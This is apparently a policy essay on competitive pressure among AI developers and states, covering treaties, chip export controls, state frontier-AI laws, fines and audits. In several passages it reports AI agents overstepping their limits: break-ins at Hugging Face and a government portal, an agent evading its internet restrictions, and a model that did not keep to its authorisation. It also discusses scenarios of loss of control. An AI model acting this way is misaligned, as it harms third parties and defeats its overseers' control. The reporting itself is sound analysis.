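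Breaking into someone's computer is normally a crime, but these break-ins are poor evidence that companies break laws to get ahead. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted them to happen, whereas Anthropic's staff chose to download pirated books and xAI chose to start its turbines without a permit. The break-ins also gave neither OpenAI nor Anthropic a head start, and they led to bad publicity and delays.

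These incidents could still be evidence of carelessness, which competition can also cause, as it seems to have done among the biologists Hill and Stein studied. An engineer who has to finish a test before a launch might not check whether it can reach the real internet. This is only a guess, and to support it investigators would need to find out whether the teams had skipped checks to save time, or whether companies under less pressure made fewer such mistakes. The tests were a safety measure, so a company that never ran them would have had no such incidents to report.

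Officials have begun to question AI developers, though an inquiry doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. In September, Josh Hawley, a U.S. senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the break-in can't have been the original reason. In October, the New York City Council heard evidence from AI companies and recently departed employees.

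### Holding back in 2026

After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work. On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On August 18, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It began releasing Astra on September 3.

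Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It paused even though its new policy no longer contained the old pledge to do so, which suggests that a company's written promises may be a poor guide to what it does. The pause was also much narrower than the one it had pledged, covering only certain kinds of training.

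OpenAI's next pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. By September 25, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as a web browser. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) also connects the decision to OpenAI's agents probing U.S. government websites over the summer, which the company had disclosed only hours before.

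Days later, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

The table shows how much of this followed something the public already knew about.

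| What the company held back | When it became public | Likely reason | Did the public already know the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest training run | August 18 | The Hugging Face break-in | Yes, for about four weeks |
| Anthropic: external hacking tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | August 31 | Break-ins during its own tests | Yes, for about a month |
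| Meta: a Muse model | By September 15 | Safety and security concerns | No known public incident |
| OpenAI: training, tests and use with tools for its most capable models | By September 25 | An agent that evaded internet limits, or agents that probed government sites | Only from OpenAI's own disclosures, at about the same time |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Results of internal tests | No, though earlier incidents were well known |

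The two August pauses are the weakest evidence of voluntary restraint. Both companies had already been embarrassed, and either might have expected regulators or customers to react if it carried on. Anthropic may also have paused before it told the public about the break-ins, in which case the table makes its pause look more forced than it was. Even so, losing two weeks of training is a real sacrifice when a leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks. The public reaction also worked much faster than the law. OpenAI paused within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, while Anthropic took at least four years to pay for the books it pirated.

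The shelved release is stronger evidence against the idea that competitors always rush ahead. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results, which outsiders wouldn't have seen if it had kept quiet. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. Few businesses would want to give an agent that ignores its limits access to their email and bank accounts, and another public incident could have hurt OpenAI more than a late release. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that buyers will prefer reliable models. It is weaker evidence of how developers would handle dangers that customers wouldn't notice, or that fall on other people.

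Meta's delay is hard to judge because most of what is publicly known about it comes from Zuckerberg. He mentioned it while implying that the industry didn't need the joint slowdown Amodei had just proposed. A delay that Meta had chosen for itself supported his argument, so he had a reason to emphasise safety over any other cause, though he may have been right.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what a pause covers. A company can stop one kind of training and move its staff and computers to another, and so lose less time than outsiders would assume from the announcement. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it will make that judgment itself, while its rivals keep training.

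## Are states held back by rules when they race?

When xAI ran gas turbines without an air permit, the NAACP could ask a judge to order the company to stop. No court can do the same to the United States, China or Russia in their dealings with each other. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its authority, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. A treaty is law, but a powerful state keeps it because others may retaliate or stop cooperating if it doesn't, much as a company keeps a public promise.

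This affects the whole right-hand side of the payoff inequality. The chance of a sanction depends on whether rivals discover the breach, through spies, satellites, defectors or inspectors, and whether they dare to act. The size of the sanction depends on what they can do. They can stop trading with the offender, build the same weapon or go to war, but each of these hurts them too. And they may be unable to punish a state with a large enough military lead.

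States expect to deal with each other for generations, which gives them a reason to keep their word that many start-ups lack. They also rarely disappear, so the selection effect probably works more slowly among states than among companies.

### One treaty without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and later described a network with about 30,000 employees that prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

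In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected otherwise couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, but imposed no serious sanction, perhaps because they wanted other arms agreements with him to succeed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

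The Soviet Union escaped punishment, but it is hard to see what it gained. It spent heavily on weapons that it is not known to have used in a war, and its main rival had already left the race in 1969, when President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still working on these weapons in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a racer that doesn't believe its rival has stopped may have no reason to stop either. Inspections in both countries might have corrected the mistake, although Soviet leaders could have found other reasons to continue.

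The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did provide for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country's inspectors counted the other's missiles, watched them being destroyed and visited sites at short notice. They also monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country around the clock. By the deadline in June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

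The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said in 2018 that the flight tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty and accused the United States of its own breaches, and no court ruled on either claim. The United States withdrew in 2019. It blamed the Russian missile, but American officials also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and could build as many such missiles as it liked.

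In the late 1980s, under the same leader, the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty that had no inspectors while largely keeping one that did. The character of the government does not easily explain this difference. The contrast suggests that inspections can restrain a state by making rivals more likely to notice a breach before the state benefits from it.

Two cases can't prove this, partly because the weapons were so different. A missile is large and has no civilian use, while the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so inspectors might have found nothing at a Biopreparat factory. States may also accept inspectors mainly when they already intend to comply, and Gorbachev wanted to get rid of the missiles. The timing of the alleged Russian breach isn't strong evidence either, because INF inspectors visited only agreed sites and could have missed a new missile even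 if inspections had continued.

Other cases show that inspections are neither always enough nor always necessary. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear sites. The United States gave up its biological weapons without inspectors checking that it did.

### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for training AI. These export controls differ from a treaty because China never agreed to them. But Americans who break them can go to prison, so court records document some of the evasion.

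In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents, they and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. The plea did not establish whether the Chinese government was involved.

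On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced the plea, and President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for secretly shipping chips, including some that other exporters would soon be able to ship with a licence. As with xAI's turbines, anyone tempted to break the rule had some reason to expect it might not last.

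Court cases cover only the smuggling that failed, so we can't use them to work out how many chips got through. Enforcement also depends on officials who may disagree with each other. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pointed to the Commerce Department's failure to put Megaspeed International on a trade blacklist, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The government is investigating an executive with ties to the company for possible chip smuggling, but it hasn't established that she smuggled any.

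Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres outside China, which generally broke no export rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department moved to restrict this on November 16, 2026. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind" American ones. If so, the controls may be slowing China down despite the smuggling. But Epoch AI found that Chinese AI models were only about seven months behind on average, so a shortage of good chips hasn't produced an equally large gap in what the models can do.

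### Would a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

The controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and some people want to go further. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that can match people at most mental work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all mental tasks. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that these same assumptions make a race a bad idea.

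The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, perhaps by making it possible to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch. The second assumption is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

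If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the United States finished it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, which contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it would need so many chips and so much power. Or China might expect to win the race, but then the United States couldn't be confident of winning. The last may be closest to the present situation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

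Winning might not make a country safe either. A system that could defeat a great power's military could also overpower its own maker if people lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this risk is highest when abilities grow very quickly, which a decisive advantage also requires, and that a race leaves less time to work on control. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. Even if the government kept control, the few people in charge of the system could become too powerful for elections and courts to restrain, and the United States might lose the democracy it was racing to protect.

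Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. In the better-known *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a state values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If the chance that its rival holds back is p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so the state should hold back if p is more than one half. If a race between both were dangerous enough to be worth only 0.2, p would only have to be more than one in six.

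However, if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better for every value of p, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The argument depends on how much governments value winning, and they may value it more than Katzke and Futerman think they should. A president who trusts his engineers may not worry much about losing control. A ruler who expects to control the system himself may even welcome the concentration of power that would harm everyone else in the country.

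States could also have reasons to race if AI develops more gradually. If AI brings wealth and better weapons without a sudden, decisive advantage, the argument that racing is self-defeating no longer applies, but being ahead is still valuable. Katzke and Futerman recognise this limit and treat preserving a general lead in technology as a separate policy, which needn't include a race to superintelligence.

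They also expect that states could check whether others were keeping an agreement not to build superintelligence, because such a project would look very different from civilian AI and wouldn't be part of the wider economy. This is doubtful if the companies that sell chatbots are also trying to build superintelligence with the same chips. Inspectors would then have to tell apart projects that look alike, as they would with a vaccine factory and a weapons factory, rather than count objects such as missiles.

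### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman see the threat of attack as a danger of racing, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think it could create stability. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. They propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, to deter rivals from trying. A state could secretly interfere with the training of a rival's model, launch a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre.

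They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. Since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, they think MAIM already describes the position of the leading states. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to different acts, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening each country's economy and armed forces.

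MAIM's main attraction is that it needs no court and no trust. But a state that hacked or bombed another's data centre would normally be committing a serious breach of international law, so each side would be enforcing one rule by threatening to break another. The state under attack might not accept the sabotage as a fair response, and could retaliate.

Governments would also find it much harder to know when to act than under nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance through AI could look like ordinary commercial research until it was nearly complete. A government that waited for proof might act too late, but acting too early might start a war over a commercial product. Even then, sabotage might only delay a rival that had spread its work over many data centres or kept copies of its models elsewhere.

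Faster progress gives rivals less time to detect a secret project. Suppose a government has a 10% chance each month of discovering a rival's project. If the project takes two years, the chance of discovering it before the end is 92%. If AI shortens the project to four months, the chance falls to 34%. A state could then have more to gain from starting a secret project, and its rivals would have a stronger reason to strike on suspicion alone. These numbers are illustrative, and AI might help the spies as much as the researchers.

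### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China took a much smaller step than either paper recommends. On September 20, 2026, during trade talks in New York, Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry later said the talks had included the two countries' first dialogue on AI (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

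After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next round for November 27. Before that round, Bessent said it would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

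The incident channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI intending it, and Australia has said that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Chinese officials might think the American government was responsible. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about.

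But the published terms don't limit what either country can build, so either could race as fast as it liked and still comply. The talks might build enough trust for a stronger agreement, although McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

Trump and Xi went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't start major military operations on its own. Following this rule takes time, and a commander who waits for a person's approval in battle may lose to one who doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its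 opponents.

Neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments also haven't publicly explained how anyone would monitor it. They have yet to decide what counts as a major operation. Even the Biological Weapons Convention had a text that members could accuse each other of breaking. This promise would be hard to check in any case, because a drone that waits for a person's approval in peacetime could attack without it in a war after a software change.

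### Taking space before anyone else

Military rules deal mainly with attacks, but a state might be able to dominate others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, include races for resources in space among the challenges that very fast technological change could bring. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A state with advanced AI and robots could build solar panels and factories in space, then use their output to build more. Its economy might eventually become larger than all the others combined. By then, other states might be unable to make it share or give anything back.

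Fast growth makes a head start worth more here too. Suppose two states compete for a limited stock of resources, and one starts two years before the other. If each state's industry doubles in size every ten years, the first will have claimed about 53% of the resources by the time they run out. If it doubles every year, the first will have claimed 80%.

The law on taking resources from space is unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. But a 2015 US law gives American companies rights to the resources they extract there, and the US government holds that extracting resources doesn't amount to claiming territory. A state that took most of the useful material in the solar system could therefore argue that it had broken no rule, though many people would think it had acted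 unfairly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on a legal framework for such claims to start now. A treaty that takes ten years to agree could arrive after somebody has taken the resources. It should also be easier to agree on fair shares while nobody knows who will be ahead, because a state with a clear lead has little reason to accept less than it could take.

The danger may not be close, since nobody has yet built a factory in space that can expand by itself. Even a clear law might not restrain the leading state if no one else had the power to enforce it. But a project large enough to matter would probably be visible from Earth for years, unlike Biopreparat's laboratories, so other states might have time to act before the leader became too strong to stop.

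## Could penalties and inspection remove the gain?

Governments have far more power over companies than over each other. They can send inspectors, impose fines, revoke permits and imprison managers. By the payoff inequality, breaking a rule is no longer worthwhile if the authorities are likely enough to discover it and the penalty is large and prompt enough. So far, American laws on frontier AI have mostly tried to make breaches easier to discover.

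### What developers have to reveal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

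New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy much of this. The table shows the three laws as of December 2026, based on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
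|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits start on January 1, 2028 |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time allowed if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
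| Statement the developer must file in order to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These laws give some public promises legal force. If a company's framework says it will test every model for hacking ability, and it releases one without the test, California's attorney general can sue. The company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It therefore has a reason to promise little or write vaguely, so that there are fewer clear promises it can be fined for breaking.

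Published promises also help outsiders find breaches. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

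The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. A cyberattack by an AI model counts as a critical safety incident if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if someone dies or gets hurt. The attack on Hugging Face isn't known to have met either condition, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under these definitions. Another category covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Requiring a report only after people have been harmed does little to prevent the first disaster.

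The reports are also confidential. From January 2027, California will publish yearly summaries without company names, so customers won't be able to use them to punish a particular developer. A company may report more honestly if its rivals and the press can't see the report, but then only officials can act on it.

### Who chooses the inspector?

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, an auditor will check each year whether a large developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. California and New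 York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another one next year. Drivers in New York and Chile could also choose who tested their cars, and stations with rivals nearby passed more of them. If several audit firms compete for a few very rich clients, the strictest firm may lose its contract.

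An experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Normally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) had auditors assigned to a random group of factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could likewise assign auditors and pay them from the fees it will already be collecting from developers. This would fix the auditors' incentives but wouldn't give them the skills they need. An earlier version of SB 53 also required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to develop, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no such requirement.

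Even an honest audit in Illinois checks only whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

Employees may know about a breach long before any auditor does. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from a defector, and whistleblowers can similarly reveal what a company is hiding. SB 53 bans developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An employee who faces retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order by showing "reasonable cause" to believe that the company broke this rule, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action even if the employee hadn't reported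 anything. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response.

However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who sells the model or builds its data centres has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors, who may do much of the testing. SB 53 itself doesn't protect a whistleblower who goes to a newspaper. A worried engineer who is protected from dismissal may still stay quiet if they own shares that will be worth millions if the company wins the race.

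### Fines that keep up with growth

The maximum penalty in SB 53 is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the late amendments. At Anthropic's run rate in May 2026, $1 million was about 11 minutes of revenue, so even a hundred violations would cost less than a day's revenue. New York also reduced its penalties, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). These fines could still matter because of the publicity, but they can't offset a valuable head start.

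The European Union's AI Act links the maximum fine to the size of the company. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider breaks its duties deliberately or through negligence. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

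Suppose a company has a turnover of $10 billion and doubles in size every year. The maximum fine it faces is $0.3 billion. If it skips a rule that would have taken six months to follow, its turnover is 41% higher than it would have been, an extra $4.1 billion a year. With a profit margin of 10%, it earns an extra $0.41 billion, so breaking the rule would be profitable even if the Commission were certain to impose the maximum fine immediately.

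The next table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. Its last two columns show the fine, as a share of turnover, needed to cancel one year's extra profit.

| Growth of the company | Extra yearly turnover from six months | Extra profit at a 10% margin | Fine needed if it is certain | Fine needed if the chance is one in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $0.25 billion | $0.025 billion | 0.25% | 0.5% |
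| Doubles every year | $4.1 billion | $0.41 billion | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Doubles every four months | $18.3 billion | $1.83 billion | 18% | 37% |

A 3% fine is twelve times the extra profit in the slow industry, so it could deter a breach even if the Commission caught only one company in ten. The fine is too small in the faster industries. The Act sets it as a percentage of turnover, so it grows with the company but doesn't account for six months being worth more in a faster industry.

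The comparison leaves out factors that could make the gain larger or smaller. If the company stays six months ahead, it earns extra profit in later years too. If rivals catch up within weeks, as they often do on Epoch AI's index, it may earn much less than $0.41 billion. Many AI developers spend more than they earn, so extra turnover may bring no profit, although it can attract investors. If the profit margin is below about 7%, the maximum fine would exceed one year's gain.

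The fine could also be larger than in the example. The Act refers to turnover "in the preceding financial year". In competition cases, the Commission uses the year before its decision. If it does the same here and fines the company in the third year after the breach, the relevant turnover would be $40 billion and the maximum fine $1.2 billion. But a lasting head start would have brought in about $2.9 billion over those three years.

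Most importantly, the Commission can not only fine a provider but also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing the European market for six months could cost far more than 3% of turnover. Many duties under the Act also take far less than six months to meet. Writing a summary of the training data might take weeks, so a 3% fine could easily deter a company from skipping it. The fine looks weakest for slow and expensive duties, such as thorough safety testing.

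### Taking back what the breach produced

Disgorgement, which takes away whatever the breach produced, avoids the problem of choosing a percentage. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied it to AI models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without properly asking them. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made it delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over an app that had collected children's data without parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

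If a developer expects to lose the model, it has little to gain by taking the data unlawfully. The Bartz settlement removed much less of that gain, because Anthropic had to destroy the pirated books but could keep its models. But Bartz differed from the FTC cases because Judge Alsup had found the training itself lawful.

Deleting a model works best soon after the breach. In Oklahoma, the land was still valuable when the court took it away four years later. A four-year-old AI model is worth almost nothing, and by then its maker has used the income from it to build better ones. A deletion order could cover later models too, but somebody would have to work out how much each one depends on the original data. A new model might have been trained partly on the old one's answers, or its designers might have learned from the old one what works.

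Sometimes deletion would also be too harsh. If a company obtained one page in a million of its training data unlawfully, destroying a model that millions of people use would hurt its customers more than the breach hurt anyone. A judge may therefore refuse to order deletion, and developers can predict that. A threat to make the company retrain the model without the unlawful data by a fixed date might be more believable.

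Governments could instead take away profits, though the FTC has less power to do this than it once did. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a provision the agency had long used to recover money from wrongdoers allows only injunctions. States can use their own laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender any profits from practices the state considers risky.

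California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, the break-in is better evidence of a race's effects than it seemed when only the technical reports were available. But no court has ruled on the accusations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

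Even if the state wins, OpenAI's profit will be hard to calculate. Any gain would have come from testing models sooner or more cheaply than a careful company could have, not from the break-in itself. The court would have to estimate when OpenAI would have released its models if it had taken more care, and what the delay would have cost.

### Stopping a breach before it pays off

A sanction can be smaller if it arrives sooner. In the earlier example, the expected gain was 10 and an immediate sanction would have cost 15 on average. If money loses value and sanctions lapse at a combined rate of 30% a year, the sanction has to arrive within about 16 months to outweigh the gain. If the company can double its money every four months, and the prize stays the same, the sanction has to arrive within about two months, and few courts decide important cases that quickly.

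One solution is to require approval before a product is released. An American drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, so it can't earn money from the drug while regulators argue about its safety. None of the three state laws requires approval of AI models. An earlier version of the RAISE Act banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, doesn't contain that ban and is closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

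New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement before developing or operating a frontier model there. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Neither law expressly lets officials reject or cancel it because a model is dangerous. A company that operates without a statement can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

Real approval takes time, and delay matters in a race. The cases of Cruise and Uber suggest that approval works only if the regulator can quickly stop companies that never asked for it. Frontier developers are easier to find than taxi drivers because they need enormous data centres, whose electricity supply is visible. But a government may hesitate to switch off a data centre that hospitals or the army also use.

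Courts can act before a case ends by issuing a preliminary injunction. An American judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, and how an order would affect the defendant and the public. An injunction can come quickly, but the NAACP asked for one against xAI's turbines in May 2026 and was still waiting in the autumn. The public interest can also count in the offender's favour. The Justice Department, for example, claimed that the turbines served national security.

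An injunction can be a serious mistake if the company turns out to be innocent, because the company may never regain the place it lost in the race. Courts can make a private plaintiff deposit money to compensate the defendant in that case. This protects innocent companies, but a neighbourhood group may not have enough money to cover a frontier developer's losses.

California filed its lawsuit about four months after the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that it was still demanding information at the end of September. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the lawsuit in November. Four months is quick for a complicated case, but at the median pace, the leading model on Epoch AI's index would have been replaced twice in that time.

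### Will the law still be there?

A company may delay complying with a law that it expects to disappear. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado had already replaced that law with a milder one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

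Congress hasn't passed a law that overrides the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. But in November, one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stricter rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January. They seem eager to investigate technology companies but haven't settled what kind of AI law they want, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A developer therefore can't be sure whether Illinois will still require audits in 2028.

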